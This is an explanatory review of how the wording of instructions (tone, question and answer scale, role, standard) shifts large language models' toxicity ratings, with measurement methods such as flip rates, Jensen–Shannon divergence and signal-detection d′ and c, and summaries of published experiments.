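# How the framing of instructions changes LLM toxicity ratings and moderation messages

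## Toxicity ratings, instructions and how a shift is measured

Publishers and online platforms rate comments for toxicity so that moderators can decide which to hide or answer, and researchers rate them to measure how hostile a forum is. Toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. People did this work first, then purpose-built classifiers, and now large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, are taking it over. An LLM works from a written instruction, usually called a prompt. The framing is the wording of that instruction, apart from the comment itself. The same comment can get different ratings under different framings.

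An invented example shows the problem. Under a news article about a cycle lane, one reader replies to another: "Did you even read this, or do you just like typing?" The remark is rude, though plenty of people would shrug it off. The site sends it to an LLM three times, always with the same definition of toxicity and the same question (how toxic is this comment, from 0 to 100?). Only the opening changes:

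- Neutral: "You moderate comments for a news site."
- Empathising: "You moderate comments for a news site. Treat every writer with empathy and kindness."
- Prescriptive: "You moderate comments for a news site. Use your authority and warn that breaking the rules has consequences."

Suppose the answers are 45, 35 and 60, and the site hides everything above 50. It would then hide the comment only under the third instruction. The stern wording may have helped the model detect hostility it had otherwise missed, or it may have made the model more likely to call any comment toxic, even a harmless one. We can't tell which from one comment.

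### Ratings and reference labels

A rater is any person or model that assigns a text a toxicity score on a scale such as 0 to 1, or a category label such as "toxic". Most uses require a yes-or-no decision, so they need a threshold, the level of perceived toxicity above which the rater flags a text.

Researchers judge a rater by comparing its ratings with reference labels, which usually come from crowd raters, people a company recruits online to label items in bulk. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known collection, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built from online comment forums. Each crowd rater read a comment and chose one of four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. The collection holds 1.8 million comments, of which 8% count as toxic. According to VentureBeat's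 *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, most comments had three to ten raters, and a few had far more.

The votes then become a single label. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses the same collection under its usual name, Civil Comments. It counts a comment as toxic when at least half of the comment's raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". Two thirds of the comments in its sample have exactly four raters, so two such votes are enough to label any of them toxic.

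A label that rests on two votes is uncertain, because people often disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Yue and Vance compared single crowd raters with the majority of the other people who had rated the same comment. A typical rater flagged about 60% of the comments that the others called toxic and 6.5% of those that they did not. An LLM that "wrongly" flags a comment has therefore disagreed with a small majority, as individual human raters also do fairly often.

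Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or disrespectful and is also likely to make people leave, but the scheme that the crowd raters followed let them apply the label if either condition held. They also question whether toxic comments are likely to make people leave. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time those people spent on the site, which suggests that hostile content keeps some readers there while it drives others away.

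### From Perspective to language models

For most of the past decade, the standard automatic rater was Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017. A program could send it a text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In some, researchers used it to measure hostility in online discussions, and in others to filter language models' training data or grade the models' output.

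Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score does not correspond to the share of people who would object to a comment, nor to how severe the comment is. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that seven out of ten people would call the comment toxic, although VentureBeat reports that the crowd data was meant to support a prediction of that sort. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is unlike any real forum. Each study chose its own threshold, often without reporting it.

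Perspective is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the last date for new usage requests and December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with migration. Yue and Vance expect LLMs to make the next round of measurements.

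Perspective took a text and returned a number, so the user had no instruction to word. Its scores could still change, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. With an LLM, the user writes the instruction. This is an advantage for a forum with its own rules, which can now state them, but it also makes the wording of the instruction part of how toxicity is measured.

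### What an instruction contains

An instruction to a rater has four parts that can change separately.

| Part | What it sets | Example of a change | Should the rating move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | The attitude and mood of the wording | Adding "please" or "be kind" | No |
| Question and answer scale | What the rater must answer, and in what form | "Is this toxic?" becomes "Is this non-toxic?" | No, once the answers are converted back |
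| Role | Who the rater is supposed to be | "A moderator" becomes "a member of the group under discussion" | Only if the role brings a different viewpoint |
| Standard | The rule for what counts as a violation | "Flag any insult" becomes "Flag only threats" | Yes |

The main prompt of Yue and Vance shows how these parts combine. It gives the model the role of a careful content moderator for comments under news articles and asks for a toxicity rating. The scale is the four answers the crowd raters used, each with a letter. The standard is part of the answers, since "toxic" includes the definition about rudeness and leaving a discussion, and "very toxic" includes a harsher version of it. The tone is flat, except perhaps for the word "careful".

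Ratings should change when the moderation standard changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests this by having models label each text separately under three moderation criteria. A model that gave the same answers under all three would look stable but fail the task, because it would be ignoring the criteria.

A change in tone, such as adding "Be kind", gives no information about the comment and does not alter the rule, so a rating that changes with it reflects something other than the comment. Tone can, however, hint at the standard. A human moderator whose manager says "use your authority" may infer that the site wants strictness and lower the threshold for calling a comment toxic. An LLM that responds to such a hint is arguably reading the instruction well. This objection is much weaker when the instruction also states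 the standard outright, since there is then nothing left to infer. Experiments on tone are therefore clearest when they state the same rule in every version.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, make a similar distinction but classify some changes differently. They sort changes to an instruction by whether they expect human annotators to react. The "neutral" changes involve the word "please", synonyms, typing errors and the order of the answer options. The "sensitive" changes include new answer scales, added definitions, requests for an explanation and emotional wording, such as a call to answer fast. They are predicting how people will react, while the table sets out how a good measuring instrument should behave. Emotional wording could well sway human raters even if a good rating ought to ignore it.

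### Two meanings of "prescriptive"

The word "prescriptive" has two unrelated uses in this field. In the cycle-lane example, it describes the attitude of a moderator who uses authority and warns of consequences. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) uses it in this sense for one of three styles in which an LLM wrote messages to simulated users. A separate classifier, Perspective, scored the toxicity.

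*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation "descriptive" when raters give their own opinion and "prescriptive" when they must all apply one fixed rule. The terms describe how much freedom raters have, so a prescriptive rule can be lenient and gently worded.

They also ran a small experiment to separate the effect of detailed guidelines from the effect of the question's wording. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition. Agreement within the groups was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively, on a scale where 0 is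 what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Asking about "criteria" did not increase agreement by itself. People agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, and without them they seem to have relied on their own opinions.

### How far ratings move

Researchers measure a framing effect by having the same comments rated under two instructions and comparing the ratings. The simplest comparison is the mean shift, which is the average rating under the second instruction minus the average under the first. For yes-or-no labels, this is the change in the share of comments flagged. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so if the second instruction leads the rater to flag 50 new comments out of 1,000 and stop flagging 50 others, the mean shift is zero.

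The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when only the instruction changes, which is 10% in that case. It captures changes that the mean shift misses. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for questions and their negations. A model that answers yes to "Is this toxic?" should answer no to "Is this non-toxic?", and the paper's inconsistency measure is the share of items on which the two answers contradict each other.

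Some studies collect many answers to each prompt and compare the whole spread of answers. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of each answer under the two prompts, and let M be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)].

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when the two distributions of answers are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. If a model calls a comment toxic in 70 out of 100 runs under one prompt and 90 out of 100 under another, the divergence is about 0.05. It measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they became harsher or milder.

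### The noise level

All of these measures differ from zero even when the instruction hasn't changed. An LLM normally chooses its words at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers each time. Setting the "temperature", the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the variation. Li and colleagues note that the answers from commercial services still vary at that setting.

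Yue and Vance measured how often labels change when the prompt stays the same. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, label a sample of 60,668 news comments twice, in separate batches, and its flags changed on 2.4% of the comments (roughly 1,450). If a researcher had reworded the prompt between the batches and found the same flip rate, the rewording would have had no visible effect.

A little algebra shows how noise and framing combine. Suppose a model flags a certain comment with probability p under prompt A and q under prompt B, and that separate runs are independent. Two runs of prompt A then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability

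p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two rerun rates. Framing adds only the square of the difference between the probabilities. If p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, reruns of A disagree 42% of the time and reruns of B 18%, an average of 30%, while a run of A and a run of B disagree 34% of the time. The shift of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate, which is still lower than the 42% for reruns of A alone. Single runs are therefore a poor way to find framing effects on borderline comments, where such effects matter most. Li and colleagues instead collected 100 valid answers for every combination of text, prompt and model, which gives a direct estimate of the probabilities.

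Divergence measures have the additional problem that small samples inflate them. In the same study, ten people answered each version of a question, while each model gave 100 answers. The average divergence between a reworded instruction and the original was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for LLMs, but the human figure barely varied from one rewording to the next (a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.14 for the models). Li and colleagues attribute the high human average largely to the small number of answers, so it is weak evidence that people are less stable raters. A fair baseline for a divergence is a rerun of the original prompt with the same number of answers.

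A framing effect must be larger than the variation between reruns of the same prompt, but that isn't enough to show that the attitude caused it. An empathising prompt differs from a neutral one in wording as well as attitude, and other kind words might have given a different result. Researchers need to test several wordings of each framing to separate the effect of kindness from the effect of one particular sentence.

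### Better judgement or a lower threshold

A shift larger than the noise may make the ratings better or worse. The measures so far cannot show which, because none of them uses the reference labels. Two rates that do are the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of toxic comments that the rater flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags.

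Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is defined as κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of comments on which the two sets agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the share of comments flagged in each. It can compare a model with the crowd or two runs of the same model. The two Haiku runs had a kappa of 0.93.

None of these numbers separates the two explanations of the cycle-lane example. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, does. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out, an observer receives some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a toxicity rater, the evidence is how toxic a comment appears. Toxic comments appear more toxic on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold lets some toxic comments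 through and catches some harmless ones. Two quantities describe the situation:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between the toxic and non-toxic groups, in units of their spread, is d′. It measures discrimination, which is how well the rater tells the groups apart regardless of its threshold. The 
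position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups is c, which is positive when the rater flags sparingly and negative when it flags readily.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 80 are toxic, the same 8% as in Jigsaw's collection. A model rates them with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 under prompt A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 under prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
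|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Non-toxic comments flagged (of 920) | 92 | 184 |
| All flags | 156 | 256 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 28% |
| Cohen's kappa with the reference labels | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.22 |

For prompt A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For prompt B, the two z-values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d′ is again 2.12. The model is equally good at telling toxic from non-toxic comments under both prompts, and only the threshold differs.

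The consequences for the forum are still large. Prompt B produces 100 more flags, 8 on toxic comments and 92 on non-toxic ones, because both flag rates rise by ten percentage points and non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by more than eleven to one. A site where a person checks every flag might accept this trade-off, but a site that deletes flagged comments automatically probably should not.

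Prompt B would look like an improvement in a study that reported only the TPR, because it raises the share of toxic comments caught from 80% to 90%, but like a clear loss of quality in a study that reported only kappa. Neither study would show that the site could have had much the same result by keeping prompt A and lowering the cut-off on its scores.

Something similar happens with real ratings. Yue and Vance used Haiku in two ways. When it chose among the crowd raters' four answers, it flagged 22% of comments, nearly three times the crowd's share, partly because it tends to take the word "you" for hostility. Its TPR was 0.651 and its FPR was 0.188. When it scored comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged only as many as the crowd had, the TPR fell to 0.366 and the FPR to 0.052. Nearly all of the difference is in the threshold, since d′ works out at about 1.27 for the first method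 and 1.28 for the second. The rise in kappa with the crowd, from 0.25 to 0.31, is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. The comparison is rough because the second method used a smaller sample and a slightly different definition.

When a rater gives scores, a researcher can also avoid choosing a threshold. Borkan and colleagues recommend measures based on the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A framing that adds ten points to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93.

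The formulas for d′ and c assume that the toxic and non-toxic groups form two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a pure change of threshold can show up as a small change in d′. The formulas also don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which often happens in small samples, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add a fraction to each count of comments before calculating the rates.

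Some evidence suggests that the split between discrimination and threshold suits language models, though most of it comes from tasks other than rating toxicity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption on models that judged texts, and found that attempts to bias the answers mainly moved the threshold and left discrimination roughly unchanged. The threshold depended on both the model and the prompt, so a measure of a model's strictness means little without the prompt used to obtain it.

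In the larger test, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of instruction, with three wordings for each condition, and counted a refusal as the equivalent of a flag. With the model and the clarity of the prompt held constant, the family of instruction accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in response bias (c) but only 8% of that in discriminability (d′). All 13 models were more ready to refuse when told to refuse harmful requests than when told to answer directly. The effects on discriminability were small and differed from model to model. The three most advanced models saw only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are uncertain. Refusing a request is also a different act from rating a comment, so only experiments on ratings can show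 whether tone, question, role and standard shift toxicity ratings in the same way.

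## Tone: emotional, polite and commanding wording

An instruction can carry tone in two ways. The writer can address the model politely, angrily or from a position of authority, as in "Please rate this comment" or "As your supervisor, I need this rated now". The writer can also ask the model to adopt an attitude while it judges, as in the empathising and prescriptive instructions in the cycle-lane example. Researchers have mostly varied how they address the model. The effects on ratings are usually small and differ between models, and some come from one particular sentence and have little to do with tone.

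### Emotional sentences

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, come closest to measuring the effect of emotion on toxicity scores. They wrote 17 sentences that express anger, joy, encouragement or insecurity, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generate 415 more at intensities from 1 to 10. The same model then scored a sample of 8,000 text snippets from the web between 0 and 1, with and without the added sentences. The mean scores were:

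| Emotion | Sentences written by people | Sentences written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.2914 → 0.2910 (−0.14%) | 0.2915 → 0.2860 (−1.89%) |
| Joy | 0.2914 → 0.2910 (−0.14%) | 0.2912 → 0.2874 (−1.30%) |
| Encouragement | 0.2916 → 0.2912 (−0.14%) | 0.2915 → 0.2877 (−1.30%) |
| Insecurity | 0.2914 → 0.2911 (−0.10%) | 0.2913 → 0.2877 (−1.24%) |

All eight means fell, but the human-written sentences had no visible effect. The first number in each cell is the score without an emotional sentence. These baseline scores should be identical, but they range from 0.2912 to 0.2916, a spread as large as the drops in the first column. The model's own sentences lowered the mean about ten times as much, but by at most 0.0055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that small differences may mean nothing. They also report only means, so larger changes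 in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

It is also unclear what the model was scoring. Patel and colleagues describe adding the emotional sentences to the snippets, so GPT-4o mini may have scored the two together. If so, adding a mild sentence to an abusive snippet would make the text less abusive overall. This would explain why angry sentences, like joyful ones, lowered the scores, a result that is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that positive emotions lead to less toxic results. Patel and colleagues also warn that the model may have been responding to its own style, because it both wrote the sentences and gave the scores.

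Other evidence suggests that the gap between human and machine authors is specific to this setup. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short emotional sentences before questions from six standard tests. On 219 medical questions, accuracy was similar whether humans or models wrote the emotional sentences. Stronger wording ("extremely angry" instead of "angry") made little difference. The emotional sentences barely changed accuracy in mathematics and medicine. Accuracy varied most in a test of everyday social reasoning, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Rating a rude comment is more like social reasoning than arithmetic, so the stable mathematics results are only weak evidence that toxicity ratings would also be stable.

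### Thanks and commands

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested how politeness affects toxicity labels. They took about 1,000 comments from Jigsaw's collection, each with at least 100 crowd ratings, and asked four models whether each comment was "Toxic" or "Non-Toxic". In one variant they added "Thank you." to the prompt. In another they turned the question into a command, as when "Which label is best?" becomes "Select the best label." They set the temperature to zero.

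| Model | Original accuracy | Labels changed by "Thank you" | Accuracy | Labels changed by the command | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 26 | 90% | 70 | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 67% | 215 | 68% | 328 | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 242 | 59% | 369 | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 116 | 77% | 180 | 78% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as the last row shows. Thanking the largest Llama model changed more than a tenth of its labels but not its accuracy, because the new errors and the corrections roughly cancelled out. A site using that model would have hidden a noticeably different set of comments.

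For GPT-3.5, the more capable model, the 26 changes look much less impressive next to another of the variants. Adding a single space to the start or end of the prompt changed 22 and 18 labels. Gratitude therefore did hardly more than a meaningless keystroke. The command had a larger effect, but it replaces more of the wording than "Thank you" does, and the experiment can't separate the commanding tone from the rewording itself. (How the wording of the question matters in its own right, including negation, is a separate issue.)

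Across all their small rewordings, Salinas and Morstatter found only weak relationships between how much people disagreed about a comment and how inconsistently a model labeled it. The correlation was 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for the largest Llama model. It was −0.23 for the smallest Llama model, whose labels tended to change more on comments where people agreed.

### Care, haste and content warnings

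Li and colleagues tested appeals to the rater's state of mind. In the task closest to rating toxicity, five openly available models rated 1,477 texts on a five-step scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Offensiveness is looser than toxicity, since a text can offend people without driving them away. The emotional versions added one of four lines to the prompt: an instruction to trust your gut reaction, to choose quickly, or to be careful with your rating, or a warning that some texts may be disturbing.

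Emotional wording affected the models' answers less than most of the other changes the researchers had expected to matter. New sets of labels had the largest effect, while definitions, requests for a justification and requests for a confidence score had a moderate one. The comparison with new labels is a little unfair, because answers on a seven-point scale cannot exactly match answers on a five-point scale. But definitions don't change the labels, and they still affected the answers more than emotional wording did. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the most stable across all the tasks.

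The study tested only one of the four lines on people, "Please be careful with your rating." It did not significantly change how they rated offensiveness. In a second task, where people named the emotion in a text, a similar request did change their answers, with a result significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues note that it affected people much more than it affected the models. However, with 18 such tests across the two tasks, about one would be significant by chance even if no wording had any effect. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person rated 20 texts and different people saw each wording. A few unusual raters in one group could therefore look like an effect of the instruction.

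The small human samples also inflate the average divergence for people (0.32 over all rewordings, against 0.22 for the models), and a rough formula shows by how much. Suppose a rewording has no effect at all. Two samples of n answers each, spread over k labels, will still differ by chance, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence will average roughly

(k − 1)/(4n ln 2).

With five labels, this is about 0.14 for the 10 human answers per text and 0.014 for the 100 model answers. The approximation is crude for samples as small as 10, especially when some labels are rarely chosen, but it shows that chance alone adds about ten times as much to the human figure as to the models' figure. The problem is worse in the emotion task, which has 13 labels.

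### Politeness and strictness

None of these experiments distinguishes better judgement from a different threshold. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, try to do this for search results rather than toxicity. Their models scored a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The collection has 3,498 query-passage pairs with human scores. The scoring rules were byte-for-byte identical in every version. Only the text around them changed, over five levels from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential, with three wordings per level.

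Politeness made little difference to most of the eight models. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose kappa with the human scores rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 under both the rudest and the most deferential prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa fell by 0.047 under deferential prompts because of a single wording, which lowered it from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two wordings at that level caused no similar drop. A researcher who had tested only the first wording would have reported a large effect of politeness. In five of the eight models, kappa varied more between wordings at the same level of politeness than between levels.

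Zhang and Li explain the DeepSeek result by strictness. Let Δ be the model's average score under the neutral prompt minus the human average, and let D be the change in the model's average when the tone changes. The model's distance from human strictness then changes by

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If A is negative, the model has moved closer to the human average and kappa should rise. DeepSeek started 0.54 points too generous, and both extremes of tone made it less generous. If the tone lowers its average by 0.1, A is −0.1 and agreement should improve. For a model that starts 0.2 points below the human average, the same drop gives an A of +0.1, and agreement should get worse. In both cases, the tone shifts the model's average without making it any better at recognising relevant passages.

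Across seven models, the correlation between A and the change in kappa was −0.68. The researchers calculated the two quantities on separate halves of the queries so that shared errors could not produce the correlation. A standard measure of how well the scores ranked the passages changed by at most 0.011. Both results fit a shift in threshold, although individual rankings did change somewhat and the evidence is correlational. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so they changed more than tone.

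The same reasoning probably applies to toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged nearly three times as many comments as the crowd when it used the crowd's answer scale. Any tone that made it more lenient would tend to raise its kappa with the crowd, whether or not it had become better at recognising hostility. A researcher might then recommend kind wording to make ratings more accurate, and find that it makes them less accurate with a model that flags too little.

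### Threats and claims of authority

Several studies compare supportive and threatening prompts, but on tasks other than rating. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* graded the quality of written answers and found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, while threatening ones gave more variable results. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and found higher accuracy with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons. The significant differences in subjects such as philosophy were around three percentage points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant differences in any subject. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that neutral wording worked best for two OpenAI models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did best under threats, though its results varied little between tones.

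*Mind Your Tone* conjectures that threats lead Gemini to spend more effort on reasoning. Zhang and Li found that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated more than twice as much reasoning text under rude prompts as under neutral ones. The extra reasoning didn't help in their study, as the model's agreement with people was lowest under rude prompts.

Tone could have a small effect on multiple-choice scores and still have a large effect on toxicity ratings. Toxicity ratings depend on the model's threshold for what counts as toxic, which can become stricter or looser. Multiple-choice questions with one right answer involve no such threshold, so if tone mostly shifts thresholds, these tests would not detect the effect.

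Claims of authority have larger effects under special conditions. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pairs of contradictory instructions. One pair asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves productivity and another arguing that it reduces productivity, each without mentioning opposing views. They put a short cue before the second instruction and recorded whether the model followed only that instruction, only the other, both or neither. They used 50 pairs, each in both orders, and 400 cues averaging eight words.

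Without a cue, the models tried to follow both instructions 87% of the time and followed only the second 4% of the time. They followed only the second 55% of the time with an authority cue, such as "As your system administrator, I'm adjusting the settings for this request", and 45% of the time with an emotional cue. Meaningless filler text of similar length raised the figure from 4% to 26%, so the meaning of the cues explains only part of the increase. Compared with the filler, authority cues added about 29 percentage points and emotional cues about 18.

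Some of the authority cues also go beyond tone. "Make this the sole focus right now" is practically an order to drop the other instruction, so a model that obeys it is following an instruction. But claims of status, which contain no such order, were also among the strongest cues, as were appeals to a debt, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you." Appeals to guilt were among the weakest. Geng and colleagues left out threats because these often make models refuse, and *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness, limited its impolite prompts to everyday rudeness. The harshest tones therefore remain little studied.

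It is doubtful how much of this applies to ratings. A rating prompt usually contains one instruction, so a supervisor's cue has no competing instruction to override. With or without the cue, the model still has to decide how toxic the comment is. The cues also give authority to the speaker, whereas a prescriptive framing gives it to the model. The results would matter more for a prompt with conflicting instructions, such as written rules that allow sarcasm followed by a final order to show zero tolerance. An authority cue before that order might well determine which one the model follows.

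### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have had a model rate identical comments under neutral, empathising and authoritative instructions while the standard stayed the same. The available evidence on ratings also comes mostly from old models:

| Source | Task | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and Morstatter | Toxicity labels | GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2 | 2023 |
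| Patel and colleagues | Toxicity scores | GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Li and colleagues | Offensiveness ratings | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B | 2023–2024 |
| Geng and colleagues | Conflicting instructions | Kimi-K2, two Qwen3 models, two Mistral models | 2024–2025 |
| Zhang and Li | Search relevance | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five cheaper models | 2025–2026 |

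Every model in the table that rated toxicity or offensiveness is about two years old or older. The recent models rated search results.

A direct test could adapt Fidone and colleagues' three prompts, which all assign the role of a social network moderator. One leaves the approach open, one requires empathy and one requires the use of authority. Those prompts were for writing messages, so a rating version would need the same question, scale and written definition of toxicity in all three, with only a sentence about attitude differing. "Be empathetic" is ambiguous here, because sympathy for the writer suggests a mild rating and sympathy for the person insulted suggests a harsh one, so the test should have a separate version for each. It also needs a version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because filler alone had a large effect on Geng and colleagues' models.

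That makes five versions. Each should have about ten wordings, because the odd Gemini result shows how much one sentence out of three can shift an average. With 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, and flag rates like those of prompt A in the earlier example (80% and 10%), the standard error would be about 0.05 for d′ and 0.025 for c. The test could then detect differences of roughly 0.14 in d′ or 0.07 in c between two framings. These estimates don't include the extra precision from using the same comments throughout.

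Each comment should go through every version five times, with the wording chosen at random each time, and the neutral version should have extra reruns with fixed wording to measure the noise. The whole procedure should then be repeated without the definition of toxicity. Excluding the noise reruns, this comes to 200,000 ratings per model, less than twice the number of labels Yue and Vance collected in their two Haiku runs.

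The second half of the test would show whether the model treats tone as a hint about the rules. If stern wording lowers the threshold only when the definition is missing, the model is probably inferring a stricter standard from the wording, and a site can prevent this by writing its standard down. If the threshold drops just as much with the definition in place, the site would have to keep the tone fixed or readjust its cut-off whenever someone edits the prompt. A change in d′ would be more surprising, given how little the instructions changed it in Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal tests.

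## How the question and the answer scale are worded

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe. This tendency, called acquiescence bias, is one reason survey researchers avoid yes/no questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" A rater who leans towards "yes" will flag more comments than one who leans towards "no", even if both see the comments the same way.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. This differs from the human tendency to agree. An obvious way to check toxicity ratings for this bias is to ask a model about the same comment twice, once whether it is toxic and once whether it is non-toxic.

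### "Toxic" and "non-toxic"

Hwang and colleagues had 14 models from 2024 and 2025 judge 1,000 comments from an older Jigsaw dataset, half of them toxic. In one prompt they asked whether the text was toxic, and in the other whether it was non-toxic. They gave each model the role of "a careful toxicity detector" and told it to think step by step, give a one-sentence reason and answer yes or no. They did not define toxicity in either prompt.

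Suppose a model is asked whether the cycle-lane comment, "Did you even read this, or do you just like typing?", is toxic, and then whether it is non-toxic. If it answers yes to both, it contradicts itself. A site that asks the first question would hide the comment, and a site that asks the second would publish it. Answering no to both is also a contradiction, but then the first site would publish the comment and the second would hide it.

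Let Y be the share of comments that get two "yes" answers and N the share that get two "no" answers. The paper's two main measures then come down to:

inconsistency = Y + N

acquiescence bias = (Y − N)/2

Acquiescence bias is the share of "yes" among all answers, minus 50%. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two opposite questions about each comment, so only contradictions can move the bias away from zero. Saying yes to both questions offsets saying no to both, so a very inconsistent model can still have no acquiescence bias.

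| Model | Inconsistency on toxicity | Acquiescence bias over four tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.2% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.9% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.7% | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.9% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.3% | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.8% | +2.2 |
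| GPT-4o | 5.5% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 3.5% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | −1.4 |

The Llama models all lean towards agreement and the GPT models towards rejection. These leans look small because the better models rarely contradict themselves, but when they do, the direction is fairly consistent. Based on the published figures, about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's contradictions are two "yes" answers, and about four in five of GPT-5's are two "no" answers.

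The acquiescence figures pool toxicity with three other tasks: judging whether an answer is truthful, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a response helps with a prohibited goal. No model has a separate figure for toxicity. Averaged over all 14 models, the rate of "yes" answers was above the overall rate for toxicity and grammar, and below it for the other two tasks. That average includes small models that were very inconsistent, so it is a poor guide to how GPT-5 judges toxic comments.

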